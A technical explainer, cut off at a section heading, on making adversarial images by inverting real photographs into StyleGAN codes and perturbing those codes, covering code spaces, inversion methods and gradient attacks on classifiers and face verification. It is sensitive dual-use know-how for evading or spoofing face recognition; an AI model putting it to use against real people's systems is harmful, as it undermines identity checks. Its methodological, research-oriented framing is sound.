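# Adversarial editing of real images by GAN inversion and StyleGAN style-space manipulation

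## StyleGAN's internal codes and what an adversarial edit is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although a person would still answer correctly. The best-known kind adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph, which viewers overlook but which makes the model identify the wrong object or person. Other attacks change what the picture shows, such as by aging a face a few years or lighting it from another side, and the result still looks like an ordinary photograph.

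Attackers often make such changes with StyleGAN, an image generator from NVIDIA that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. Changing the code changes the picture. A real photograph has no code, so the attacker must first search for one from which StyleGAN nearly reproduces the photograph, a step called inversion. The copy is rarely exact, and its flaws, as well as the deliberate change, may cause the attacked model to err. A reported success rate can therefore include errors caused by the copying rather than the edit.

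### Why a pixel bound misses these edits

Researchers usually define "looks the same" by a distance between pixel values. Given a classifier F and a photograph x, the attacker looks for an image x′ with ‖x − x′‖_p < ε and F(x′) ≠ F(x). Here ε is small, and p sets how the change is measured: p = 0 counts the changed pixels, p = 2 gives the Euclidean length of the change, and p = ∞ takes the largest change at any single pixel. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, hold that staying within such a bound is sufficient but not necessary to fool the human eye.

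Two images can show recognizably the same person without being close in pixel values. When a smile parts the lips, some pixels change from dark red to nearly white, a jump of perhaps a hundred brightness levels out of 255, while a common L∞ bound permits eight. A change of lighting alters almost every pixel at once. Even a slight rotation, which people barely notice, produces a large distance, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out. The same paper notes that removing a few important edges can alter what a person perceives while the distance stays small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) goes further than Poursaeed and colleagues and calls closeness in these norms neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, though the disagreement is mostly about how small ε has to be.

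This mismatch matters in practice because a defence built for one threat model, the set of changes a defender assumes an attacker may make, can fail on another. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested classifiers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against five kinds of attack, including recolouring and spatial distortion. A classifier trained against L∞ perturbations had 0.5% accuracy against the union of the five attacks, and one trained against L2 perturbations had 12.3%.

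Laidlaw and colleagues also distinguish two wider threat models. The perceptual threat model contains every change that humans cannot perceive, and the unrestricted one contains any image that a classifier and people label differently. A visibly aged face falls outside the first and inside the second. For face recognition, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, use "general semantic attack" for slight changes of pose, expression, age or accessories that mislead the model while the person stays recognisable. There is no formula for checking that the person is still recognisable, so attackers limit how far they move the latent code and then inspect the pictures, or ask other people to, as Poursaeed and colleagues did in a user study.

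### From random numbers to a picture

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. After training, the attacker needs only the generator. In older designs, the generator's input code entered only at the first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, in which the code acts on every layer. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) revised the design into StyleGAN2.

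StyleGAN starts with z, a vector of 512 numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. A mapping network of eight fully connected layers turns z into w, another vector of 512 numbers. The values of z must follow a fixed distribution, but some combinations of properties are rare or missing in the training photographs (few show long-haired men, for example). A generator working directly from z would have to distort the space of z to avoid those combinations. The mapping network can undo much of this distortion, so a direction in the space of w corresponds more closely to a single property of the picture.

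The part that draws the picture, the synthesis network, always starts from the same learned block of 4 × 4 positions with 512 channels. Each channel is a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly some learned pattern is present at each position. Since the starting block never varies, everything particular to one image must enter later. It enters mainly through the style values. Every layer has its own affine map, a matrix multiplication plus an offset, that converts w into one style value per incoming feature map. The layer then multiplies its convolution weights by these values:

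m_ijk = s_i · v_ijk

Here v_ijk is a trained weight, i numbers the incoming feature map, j the outgoing one, k the position within the filter, and s_i is the style value. This step is called modulation. Demodulation then divides the weights leading to each outgoing map by the square root of the sum of their squares, which keeps any map from growing out of proportion. Because of this division, doubling all the s_i of a convolution layer has practically no effect, and an edit to the style values matters only if it changes the proportions between channels.

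After each convolution, the layer adds a grid of random noise, scaled by a learned factor. The resolution doubles step by step from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024. At each resolution, a colour-output layer (tRGB) converts the feature maps into red, green and blue values. StyleGAN2 enlarges these partial images and sums them into the final one.

Two later versions of StyleGAN appear in attack experiments. StyleGAN3 filters its internal signals so that fine texture no longer sticks to fixed pixel positions, and its number of layers no longer depends on the output resolution (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *GAN Inversion*). StyleGAN-XL (2022) scales the StyleGAN3 design up to ImageNet's thousand object classes.

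### Five places to put a code

An editor can intervene at any stage of this process, and each stage defines a space of possible codes. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) gives the sizes of W, W+ and S for a 1024-pixel StyleGAN2. The sizes for the feature space F follow from the feature maps described in *The Devil is in the Details* (Bobkov, Titov and colleagues, 2024).

| Space | What the code contains | Size |
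|---|---|---|
| Z | the random input vector z | 512 |
| W | one vector w, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | a separate vector w for each of 18 layers | 18 × 512 = 9,216 |
| S | the style values themselves, one per channel | 9,088 (6,048 on convolution layers, 3,040 on colour-output layers) |
| F | one intermediate feature map, plus W+ vectors for the layers after it | 131,072 for a 16 × 16 map or 2,097,152 for a 64 × 64 map, plus the vectors |

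In ordinary generation, all 18 layers receive the same w. Giving each layer its own vector lets the generator produce images that it would never produce from a random z, which helps with photographs that have no exact counterpart in W. F widens the range of images much further. *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* (Kang, Kim and Cho, 2021) used 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 feature maps to invert off-centre or tilted faces, which W+ handles badly. According to *MambaStyle* (2025), W+ and F are now the two spaces that inversion methods commonly use.

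Larger spaces allow closer copies of a photograph because their codes hold more numbers. A colour photograph of 1024 × 1024 pixels holds 3,145,728 numbers. A code in W summarises it in 512, whereas a 64 × 64 feature map has two thirds as many numbers as the photograph, so a near-perfect copy is unsurprising. But such a code can store the photograph's details without making much use of what the generator has learned about faces. Bobkov and colleagues report that codes in F reconstruct images almost perfectly but are hard to edit.

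W+ and S have almost the same number of dimensions, but the vectors in W+ control different numbers of style values. According to the layer-by-layer list from Wu and colleagues, one 512-number vector at 8 × 8 resolution sets 1,024 style values, 512 for a convolution layer and 512 for the colour output, while the network's last vector sets only 64. Each vector can contribute at most 512 dimensions, and no more than the number of values it sets, so codes in W+ can cover at most 7,040 of the 9,088 dimensions of S. An attacker who changes style values directly can therefore produce combinations that no code in W+ yields.

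Style channels are also more specific. Wu and colleagues sampled 500,000 codes and had pretrained classifiers score the resulting faces for attributes such as grey hair or a smile. They then measured how closely each coordinate is tied to a single attribute, with 1 as the best possible score. W scored 0.54 and S 0.75. In a separate comparison using differently sampled images, W+ scored 0.54 and S 0.63. Changing one coordinate of W tends to alter several features, whereas a well-chosen style channel may alter only the hair or only the mouth.

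### Which layers control what

Karras, Laine and Aila showed what the styles at different resolutions control by generating two faces and copying some of the styles of one into the other. Styles at 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 carried pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. Styles at 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 carried smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. Those from 64 × 64 upwards carried mainly the colour scheme and fine texture. In W+, these groups are the first four vectors, the next four and the last ten. The pattern also holds for other subjects. In a model of bedrooms, Poursaeed and colleagues write, the coarse layers control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers control the furniture, and the fine layers control colours and materials.

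The 3,040 colour-output channels have a narrower effect: when Wu and colleagues perturbed them at random, colours changed but shapes did not. Noise has the least effect on content. It determines where single hairs, freckles or pores fall, without changing pose or identity. Even so, Poursaeed and colleagues generally found their classifiers easier to fool through the noise than through the styles, although they caution that different step sizes make the comparison uneven.

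### Three images: x, x_rec and x_adv

Write x for the source image, G for the generator, c for a code in any of these spaces and δ for the attacker's change to it. The whole procedure then fits in three lines:

```
c      =  the code that inversion finds for x
x_rec  =  G(c)
x_adv  =  G(c + δ)
```

Inversion searches for the code c that minimizes the distance between G(c) and x, either by direct optimization or with a trained encoder network, and some methods also adjust the generator. The attacker then chooses δ so that the target model makes an error. Some attacks leave c unchanged and modify the generator's weights, or add back detail that the reconstruction lost, but they also start from x_rec.

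The attacker thus perturbs the reconstruction and never the photograph itself. The total difference between the attacked image and the source splits into two parts:

x_adv − x = (x_adv − x_rec) + (x_rec − x)

The first part is the edit and the second is the inversion error, which is seldom zero for real photographs. In the 2019 StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues searched W for codes that match given images. The search reproduced StyleGAN2's own pictures almost perfectly, but its copies of real photographs differed clearly from the originals, even for photographs from the training set. Searching a larger space than W reduces the error. Inversion error is absent only when the attack starts from a picture the generator made, as in many of the examples that Poursaeed and colleagues produced from random seeds. Success on such pictures is weak evidence of how an attack would perform on a real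 person's photograph, because the target model is never tested on an imperfect copy.

### How the target model answers

An image classifier computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong class scores highest, while a targeted attack requires one particular wrong class to do so.

A face verification system crops and aligns the face in a photograph, and a neural network converts it into an embedding, a vector that should lie close to the vectors of other photographs of the same person. The system then computes the similarity between this embedding and that of an enrolled photograph, usually the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system declares a match. Operators set the threshold by the false positive rate they will tolerate. At a rate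 of 0.01, which Shapira and colleagues give as an example, the system wrongly accepts one in a hundred pairs of different people. A lower rate requires a higher threshold, which makes impersonating someone harder and escaping recognition easier.

Inversion can cause part of the drop in match score that is credited to an adversarial edit. Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and a photograph matches its owner's enrolled picture at 0.60. The reconstruction matches at 0.45 and the edited image at 0.30. The system rejects the edited image, so the attack counts as a success, but half of the drop occurred before the attacker changed the code. A researcher can detect this with a reconstruction-only control, which runs the target model on x_rec alone.

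### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model and can compute its gradients, which show how small changes to the code would change the model's output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or has no access to the model at all. An attacker without access usually computes the attack on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers, meaning that the same image also misleads the target. Shapira and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the original model but is unaware of the defence added to it.

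Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the target model gives the answer the attacker wants, and robust accuracy is the share on which it is still correct. For an untargeted attack, the two sum to 100% if researchers compute both over the same images, but often they don't, because some leave out images that the model misjudged before the attack. In a targeted attack, the model can also assign an image to a third class, and that image counts towards neither figure. For face verification, Shapira and colleagues track the robust true positive rate, which is the share of genuine pairs that the system still accepts under attack.

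For likeness to the source, researchers often report LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's features. Both images pass through a pretrained network. At each layer one rescales the activations so that the channel values at every position form a vector of length 1, divides by the square root of the layer's width times its height, and strings the results of all layers into one long vector φ. The distance is then

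d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

and lower means more alike. The original version also weights the features according to human judgements, a refinement that Laidlaw and colleagues leave out. In their own study with human raters LPIPS agreed well with people across seven types of adversarial perturbation. It is still a neural network, though, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes can often reverse its verdict on which of two images lies closer to a third. It also measures general resemblance rather than identity, so a new hairstyle may raise it although the person is plainly the same. And the figure depends on the reference image: measured from x it includes the inversion error, measured from x_rec it leaves that error out.

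## Three ways to invert a photograph: optimization, encoders and generator tuning

An attacker can find a code for a photograph by optimization, changing the code step by step until StyleGAN's output resembles the photograph. This takes minutes per photograph. An encoder, a network trained beforehand on many photographs, predicts a code in a fraction of a second but usually gives a poorer copy. Generator tuning starts from a code that is only roughly right and adjusts the generator's weights until that code yields the photograph. Researchers developed all of these methods for ordinary photo editing, so they tested how closely the copies match the originals and how well edits work on the copies.

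### Searching for a code

Optimization keeps the generator fixed and treats the code as the unknown. The attacker generates an image from some starting code, measures its distance from x, computes the gradient of that distance with respect to the code, takes a small step that reduces the distance, and repeats. A general form of the objective is

(c*, n*) = argmin over c and n of [ LPIPS(x, G(c, n)) + λ_p · ‖x − G(c, n)‖² / N + λ_n · R(n) ]

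Here c is one vector in W or 18 vectors in W+, n stands for the noise grids that StyleGAN's layers add, N is the number of pixel values, and R is a penalty on the noise. The two λs weight the terms.

Most methods keep only some of these terms. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, searched W+ with the pixel term and a perceptual loss computed from four layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, but no noise term. When they tried pixel error alone, the search found no good copy. The projection method that Karras and colleagues published with StyleGAN2 minimizes LPIPS plus the noise penalty, without a pixel term, as restated by Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*.

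The noise penalty exists because the noise grids can store a lot of information. One grid at the final resolution holds 1,048,576 values, so an unrestricted search could store much of the photograph in the noise and little of it in the code. Editing the code would then change only part of the image. Roich and colleagues write that the penalty keeps vital information out of the noise, which then plays only a minor role in the final image. Image2StyleGAN++, the 2020 successor to *Image2StyleGAN*, deliberately uses the noise for storage. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), it puts as much meaningful content as possible into the W+ code and stores fine detail in the noise.

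The starting code also affects the result of optimization. For faces, Abdal and colleagues got a lower final loss when they started from the average code than from a random one (0.309 against 0.351, in units of 100,000), and the resulting code was closer to the average. For cats, dogs, paintings and cars, a random start worked better. They took this to suggest that faces form a single cluster in the code space, with everything else scattered around it.

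StyleGAN2 is easier to search than the first StyleGAN because of how Karras and colleagues trained it. They added a penalty to the generator's training,

E over w and y of ( ‖J_wᵀ y‖₂ − a )²

where J_w is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every coordinate of w, y is an image of random pixel values, and a is a running average of the lengths ‖J_wᵀ y‖₂. The penalty is smallest when a step of fixed size in W changes the picture by about the same amount wherever it starts and whichever way it goes. On faces, adding it lowered the perceptual path length, which measures how much LPIPS changes under a small step in the code, from 158.0 to 122.5. Gradient descent then meets fewer regions where the picture barely responds or changes abruptly.

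Optimization is slow. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 graphics card, Roich and colleagues needed about a minute for 450 steps in W and four and a half minutes for 2,100 steps in W+.

### Why W+ copies better and edits worse

Abdal and colleagues could not get a reasonable copy of a real face by searching W. Searching W+ gave them a faithful copy, apart from some smoothing and missing small details. The search in W failed partly because W is small, and partly because the codes StyleGAN uses in training cover only faces like those in its training photographs. Those faces may not include a particular person with a particular haircut and lighting.

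Using W+ codes and a generator trained only on human faces, the same researchers made recognizable copies of cats, dogs, paintings and cars. These codes lay much farther from the average face code than the codes for faces did, at a distance of about 83 for cars compared with 31 for faces. When the researchers blended the codes of two unrelated non-face pictures, the outline of a human face showed through in the intermediate images. They conjecture that the early layers still build a face and the later layers paint over it. Edits depend on the code describing the photograph in terms the generator has learned, and a close copy therefore doesn't prove that an edit will work.

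The search also copies defects and depends on careful cropping. If someone erases the nose from a photograph, the copy has no nose either. Shifting a face 140 pixels to the right raised the loss from 0.309 to 0.782, and a shift could prevent a valid face from appearing.

Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, attribute the poor edits to two differences between W+ and W codes. In W+, the layers may receive different vectors, and each vector may lie outside the range that the mapping network produces. Neither normally happens in StyleGAN's training, so there is no reason to expect good pictures from such codes. For their most direct evidence, they generated a picture of a car from a code in W and edited that code successfully. They then inverted the picture into W+ and got a nearly identical car, but the same edits warped its shape. Since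 the two starting pictures look alike, the difference must come from the codes.

Tov and colleagues call this conflict the distortion-editability trade-off, where distortion means the difference between source and copy. Roich and colleagues measured distortion and editability on faces. Moving from W to W+ lowered the mean squared pixel error from 0.08 to 0.043, but the same pose edit turned the head by only 11.15 degrees in W+, compared with 15 degrees in W. An attacker who perturbs a W+ code may therefore start closer to the source but produce weaker or less natural edits.

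### Predicting the code in one pass

To train an encoder E, one minimizes the copying error over a large collection of photographs,

Σ_i L(x_i, G(E(x_i)))

while the generator stays fixed. The cost falls on this training, and each new photograph then needs only one pass through the network. Encoders also tend to give more editable codes than a search. Tov and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of neural networks, which keeps the outputs for different photographs in a compact region, whereas a search may end at any point that happens to reproduce the image.

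The pSp encoder (pixel2style2pixel), published in 2020 by Richardson and colleagues, was the first trained for W+. It predicts the vectors for all layers in parallel. For faces, its loss adds an identity term to the pixel error and LPIPS. This term falls as the embeddings of the photograph and its copy move closer together in ArcFace, a face-recognition network. Copies from such an encoder may match their originals better on ArcFace than on a recognition model not used in training, which matters if ArcFace is also the attacker's target.

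In-domain inversion (IDInvert), also from 2020, trains its encoder with a discriminator that penalizes unrealistic reconstructions. The survey *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (2025) classifies it as a hybrid method, in which the encoder supplies a starting code and optimization refines it. The optimization then starts near a plausible face and needs fewer steps.

For e4e, short for "encoder for editing", Tov and colleagues changed pSp so that its codes stay near W. The encoder predicts one vector and a set of offsets:

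E(x) = (w, w + Δ_1, …, w + Δ_17)

For the first 20,000 training steps, all the offsets are zero, so the encoder learns to encode each image as well as it can with a single vector. It then gains one more offset every 2,000 steps, starting with the coarse layers. A penalty on the sum of the offsets' lengths, Σ‖Δ_i‖₂, keeps the layers' vectors similar.

Similar vectors could still all lie outside W. The distribution of vectors in W has no formula, so e4e prevents this with a latent discriminator, a small four-layer network that takes single vectors as input instead of images. The discriminator learns to distinguish vectors produced by StyleGAN's mapping network from those produced by the encoder, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.

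### What staying near W costs

Tov and colleagues compared e4e with a version of their encoder without either device, which for faces amounts to pSp. On the CelebA-HQ test set of celebrity photographs, the spread among the vectors of one code averaged 325 without the devices and 20 with them. They also generated pictures from 5,000 random codes in W and encoded them. The average distance between the original and returned codes was 365 for the plain encoder and 58 for e4e.

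The copies became worse in exchange, with pixel error on faces rising from 0.03 to 0.05 and LPIPS from 0.17 to 0.23. To test whether the edits improved, the researchers showed 87 people pairs of pictures and asked which looked more realistic. Participants favoured e4e in 86% of answers for edited faces, 82% for edited cars and 87% for edited horses, but only 56% for unedited copies of faces.

The automatic measures disagreed. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images, and lower values are meant to indicate more realism. On edited faces, the plain encoder had the better FID, 62 against 81 for e4e, but e4e scored better on another measure of the same kind. To illustrate the problem, Tov and colleagues imagine a method that adds a realistic beard to every man. Each picture would look real, but the statistics of the whole set would change. Later papers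 still rank edits by FID, but those rankings deserve less weight than the answers of human raters.

"Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation", which introduced the e4e encoder, proposed a consistency test. The test inverts a photograph, edits the code, generates the edited picture, inverts that picture, undoes the edit, and measures how far the final code is from the first. The average distance on faces fell from 54.7 to 22.3 with e4e. Part of this improvement may be automatic, because an encoder that confines its codes to a smaller region will also produce smaller distances between them.

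The trade-off between likeness and realistic edits is continuous. When researchers moved gradually from a photograph's pSp code to its e4e code, the likeness declined and the edited pictures became more realistic. An attacker can choose any point between the two codes. With e4e, the main loss is in the particular person's appearance, and its copies often show someone who merely resembles the subject.

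Comparisons of editability can mislead if they apply the same numerical step to every inversion method. That step can change a picture strongly with one method and hardly at all with another, and a picture that has hardly changed still resembles its source. In *HyperStyle*, Alaluf, Tov and colleagues (2021) therefore compare likeness at equal edit strength, which they measure with classifiers for pose and smile.

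### Tuning the generator around a pivot

Roich and colleagues avoid much of the trade-off by changing the generator. Their method, pivotal tuning inversion (PTI), first searches W using the StyleGAN2 objective. The resulting pivot, w_p, gives an editable face that only roughly resembles the subject.

The second step holds w_p fixed and adjusts the generator's weights θ. Starting from the original weights, it minimizes

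L_pt = LPIPS(x, G(w_p; θ*)) + λ · ‖x − G(w_p; θ*)‖²

where θ* denotes the changed weights. After 350 steps at a low learning rate, the same code yields a close copy of the photograph. The details that W could not express are now in the weights, and the code is still an ordinary one in W, to which the usual edits apply.

Changing the weights also affects the pictures from other codes. To limit this, each step can draw a random vector z, turn it into w_z with the mapping network, and take a point on the way from the pivot towards it:

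w_r = w_p + α · (w_z − w_p) / ‖w_z − w_p‖₂

With α = 30, this point lies 30 units from the pivot. The locality term then compares what the old and the new generator produce there:

L_R = LPIPS(G(w_r; θ), G(w_r; θ*)) + λ_R2 · ‖G(w_r; θ) − G(w_r; θ*)‖²

The full objective is L_pt + 0.1 · L_R. L_R keeps the generator close to its original behaviour away from the pivot but lets it change at the pivot. This matters most when one generator has to reproduce several people. In a model tuned to twelve people, random codes produced nearly the original faces with L_R, but flawed faces and shifted identities without it.

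On the first thousand CelebA-HQ test photographs, PTI reached a pixel error of 0.014, about a third of the error of a W+ search. Identity similarity, the match score that a face-recognition network gives the source and its copy, was 0.90 for PTI, 0.85 for the W+ search, 0.80 for the W search and 0.75 for e4e. A pose edit turned the head in the PTI copy by 14.86 degrees, almost as far as with a plain W code. When all methods turned the head by an equal ten degrees, identity similarity was 0.78 for PTI, 0.77 for the W+ search, 0.75 for the W search and 0.72 for e4e, so PTI's lead over the W+ search fell from 0.05 to 0.01.

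The choice of pivot matters. Starting from the average code or a random one left much more distortion, and a pivot in W+ made edits weaker. Adjusting the pivot together with the weights made almost no difference, so the method keeps the pivot fixed.

PTI needs another tuning run for a photograph of someone new, and that run changes a generator of roughly 30 million weights. One run can cover several people, but the time it takes grows in proportion to their number. Alaluf and colleagues also found that PTI reproduces the blur of a low-resolution source, because it fits the weights to that one image, including its flaws. Some attacks use the same procedure with a different loss to produce weights that fool a classifier.

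### Predicting the weight changes

Alaluf and colleagues made generator tuning faster with HyperStyle, which uses a hypernetwork, a network that predicts the weights of another network. HyperStyle first obtains a code in W from a version of e4e. The hypernetwork then takes the photograph and the image generated from that code, and predicts changes to the generator's weights.

A separate prediction for each of the 30 million weights would require a hypernetwork with about three billion parameters of its own. HyperStyle instead predicts one number for each pair of feature maps:

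θ̂_ij = θ_ij · (1 + Δ_ij)

Here θ_ij is the filter that leads from incoming map j to outgoing map i. Adjusting each filter separately resembles changing the style values but gives much finer control. A style value scales an incoming map by the same factor for all outgoing maps, so a layer with 512 maps on each side has 512 style values, while HyperStyle can set 262,144 offsets, one per filter. Using a single offset for each filter and sharing some parameters between layers shrinks the hypernetwork to 332 million parameters.

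HyperStyle leaves the colour-output layers unchanged because altering them harmed later edits, and the coarse layers unchanged because the first code already captures pose and overall shape. It works in several passes, each comparing the photograph with the latest copy and correcting the offsets. Identity similarity was 0.66 after one pass and 0.76 after ten.

The hypernetwork can adjust to some pictures unlike those it was trained on, such as paintings and animated characters, but some images still need optimization. *Localized Latent Editing for Dose-Response Modeling in Botulinum Toxin Injection Planning* (2026) describes an encoder based on HyperStyle for photographs of patients with strongly asymmetric faces. A single pass gave unsatisfactory copies because the training photographs showed mostly healthy people, so the researchers added 30 optimization steps with extra weight on the eyes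 and mouth.

### Error, likeness and time on one test set

Alaluf and colleagues ran the main methods on the same CelebA-HQ test photographs. One of these methods, ReStyle, passes the photograph and the latest copy through an encoder several times to correct the code. HyperStyle later corrected the generator's weights in a similar way. "Search in W+" uses the StyleGAN2 optimization method for up to 1,500 steps. Lower is better in every column except identity similarity.

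| Method | What it finds | LPIPS | Pixel error | Identity similarity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in W+ | code | 0.09 | 0.020 | 0.78 | 227.6 |
| PTI | code and weights | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.85 | 55.7 |
| IDInvert | code | 0.22 | 0.061 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| pSp | code | 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| e4e | code | 0.20 | 0.052 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| ReStyle with pSp | code | 0.13 | 0.030 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
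| ReStyle with e4e | code | 0.19 | 0.041 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| HyperStyle | code and weights | 0.09 | 0.019 | 0.76 | 1.23 |

The encoders are much faster than optimization but lose much of the likeness. e4e is about 2,000 times faster, but its copies score only 0.50 for identity similarity to their sources. HyperStyle nearly matches optimization's likeness in about a second, and PTI is the most faithful method in the table. The encoders and HyperStyle were all trained with some measure of likeness beyond pixels, but PTI's objective contains no identity term, so its high score does not come from training against a recognition network.

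LPIPS does not capture all of these differences. The W+ search, PTI and HyperStyle all score 0.09, but their identity similarities range from 0.76 to 0.85. A low LPIPS is therefore weak evidence that a face-recognition system will accept the copy as the same person.

IDInvert's very low score calls for some caution. A time of 0.04 seconds leaves hardly any room for optimization, which suggests that the test used only the encoder and skipped the refinement that makes the method a hybrid.

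Figures from different papers can't be compared directly either. On CelebA-HQ faces, e4e's LPIPS is 0.20 in this comparison, 0.23 in the one by Tov and colleagues and 0.40 in the one by Roich and colleagues. Its identity similarity is 0.50 in this comparison and 0.75 in Roich and colleagues'. These discrepancies may come from differences in the recognition network, the image resolution or the choice of photographs.

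### Storing details in a feature map

Latent codes most often lose hats, hands, earrings and backgrounds. A style value acts equally at every position of a feature map, so a code cannot directly place a flower above the left ear. Position has to come from the filters that the generator learned in training. These filters can place eyes and mouths because they appear in the same place in nearly every training picture, but hats and backgrounds vary too much. An encoder that writes to a feature map directly can put the flower in the right place.

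*MambaStyle* tests the W+ code and the feature map separately by adding glasses to faces. Using only the W+ code degraded textures, background and skin tone. Using only the feature map preserved these details, but the glasses were faint and slightly blurred. The researchers needed both to add clear glasses while preserving the details.

A detail written into a feature map stays where it is when the code changes. If the map stores a closed mouth, an edit that opens the mouth conflicts with the stored version. Bobkov and colleagues address this problem in StyleFeatureEditor by training in two phases.

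The first phase trains the model only to reconstruct photographs. A network called the Inverter takes a photograph and predicts a W+ code and a feature map with 512 channels at 64 × 64 positions. The generator computes another feature map of the same size from the code, and a module called the Fuser merges the two. The generator's remaining layers turn the merged map into a picture. The loss applies to both this picture and one made from the code alone, because otherwise the network could store everything in the feature map and fail to learn a useful code.

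The second phase freezes the Inverter and trains a Feature Editor to change the map to suit an edit. Ideally this would use pairs of photographs that show the same person before and after the edit, but such pairs hardly exist. Bobkov and colleagues make substitutes with e4e. They encode a photograph, which gives a code w_E, and add an editing direction d, such as greater age. The two codes yield an unedited and an edited picture, as well as two feature maps, whose difference

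Δ = F(w_E) − F(w_E + d)

marks where the edit acts and how. The Feature Editor receives Δ together with the detailed map that the Inverter found for the unedited picture, and learns to produce a map that gives the edited picture. To keep it from losing detail, the same phase also has it reproduce real photographs with Δ set to zero. When the researchers left out that part, LPIPS rose from 0.019 to 0.037.

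Their other ablations show that the trade-off persists inside the feature space. Without the Feature Editor, copies improved slightly, to an LPIPS of 0.016, but edits stopped working. With a smaller map of 16 × 16 positions, edits still worked, but LPIPS rose to 0.064. The complete method scored 0.019 on CelebA-HQ, compared with 0.085 for PTI and 0.199 for e4e. It took 0.07 seconds per image on a Tesla V100 GPU, while PTI took 124 seconds on the same hardware.

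### Where inversion stands in 2025 and 2026

*MambaStyle*, from May 2025, simplifies this scheme. One encoder predicts the code and the features, a second module incorporates the editing direction into the feature map, and both train together in a single stage on StyleGAN-generated images. The name refers to Mamba, a type of network layer that processes long sequences with computation proportional to their length. On CelebA-HQ, its LPIPS of 0.025 is slightly worse than StyleFeatureEditor's, but its pixel error is lower, at 0.001 compared with 0.002. On photographs of cars, it does better on both measures. It has 105 million parameters, about a quarter of StyleFeatureEditor's 429 million.

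Its claim to be three times faster, at 0.023 seconds against 0.070, is less certain. Its times for the older methods are identical to those Bobkov and colleagues published, so the comparison may mix times measured on different hardware. Both methods are fast enough for an attacker to invert thousands of photographs in a few minutes.

Measured by LPIPS, copies are now about ten times closer to the original than e4e's. But the main comparisons in these two papers do not include identity similarity, and the earlier table showed that copies with equal LPIPS can have different match scores. A separate test is still needed to find out whether a face-recognition system treats these copies as the same person, and at what score.

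Methods that copy photographs more accurately have not displaced W+. *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) still uses it, on the ground that photographs are hard to embed in Z or W. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) adapted encoders for W, W+, S and F to move attributes such as glasses from one picture to another. The W+ encoders moved attributes most cleanly, though their copies were slightly poorer. The best of them overall was based on pSp, so even e4e's advantage over pSp depends on the task. The survey *Image Inversion* (2025) still lists balancing fidelity, editability and computation as a challenge for GAN inversion.

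Editing remains the open problem for feature-based methods. StyleFeatureEditor learns to edit from images that e4e produced, and it can apply only changes that e4e's latent code can express. Bobkov and colleagues trained it on 13 directions, and a version trained on six could still apply directions it had not seen, but all the directions were recognizable changes such as age, hairstyle or expression. A direction that an attacker computes from a target model's gradients may not resemble any of them, and neither paper's experiments include one.

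## Perturbing the whole latent code with the target model's gradients

Once inversion has produced a code c, an attacker with white-box access can compute how each coordinate of that code affects the target model's answer. The generator and the target model are both differentiable, so together they form one long function from code to answer. Let L be a number that falls as the attack comes closer to success, such as the match score between the edited face and its owner's enrolled photograph. The gradient of L with respect to the perturbation δ is

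∇_δ L = J_Gᵀ · ∇_x L

Here ∇_x L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, which an ordinary noise attack follows directly, and J_G is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every coordinate of the code. Multiplying by J_Gᵀ discards the pixel changes that no small change in the code can produce. For a code in W and a 1024 × 1024 colour image, at most 512 independent directions remain out of more than three million, and an arbitrary noise pattern lies almost entirely outside them.

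The attacker then steps against the gradient g = ∇_δ L and shortens the perturbation if it has become too long:

```
δ  ←  δ − α · g / ‖g‖
δ  ←  β · δ / ‖δ‖₂        if ‖δ‖₂ > β
```

The step size is α and the limit is β. The attacker repeats both lines, generating a new image each time, until the model makes a mistake or the steps run out. Applied to pixels, this procedure is the standard attack called projected gradient descent (PGD).

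### What a limit on the code controls

For a small δ, the image changes by about J_G · δ. The visible change therefore depends on the generator as well as on the length of δ, and two perturbations of equal length can alter very different numbers of pixels. The penalty that Karras and colleagues added to StyleGAN2's training evens out these differences in W, but only on average over random directions, while an attacker chooses a direction deliberately. The training also never covers most of W+.

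Two perturbations that change the pixels by the same amount may still differ in meaning. One may only dim the light, while the other gives the face a different person's nose and jaw. A limit on the length of δ does not distinguish between them.

Within one generator, a smaller β generally gives a smaller edit, so researchers can compare an attack at several strengths. Values of β for different generators or code spaces have no common scale. Setting β to zero gives x_rec rather than the original photograph, so the final image contains the inversion error in addition to any change β allows.

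### Fooling classifiers through styles and noise

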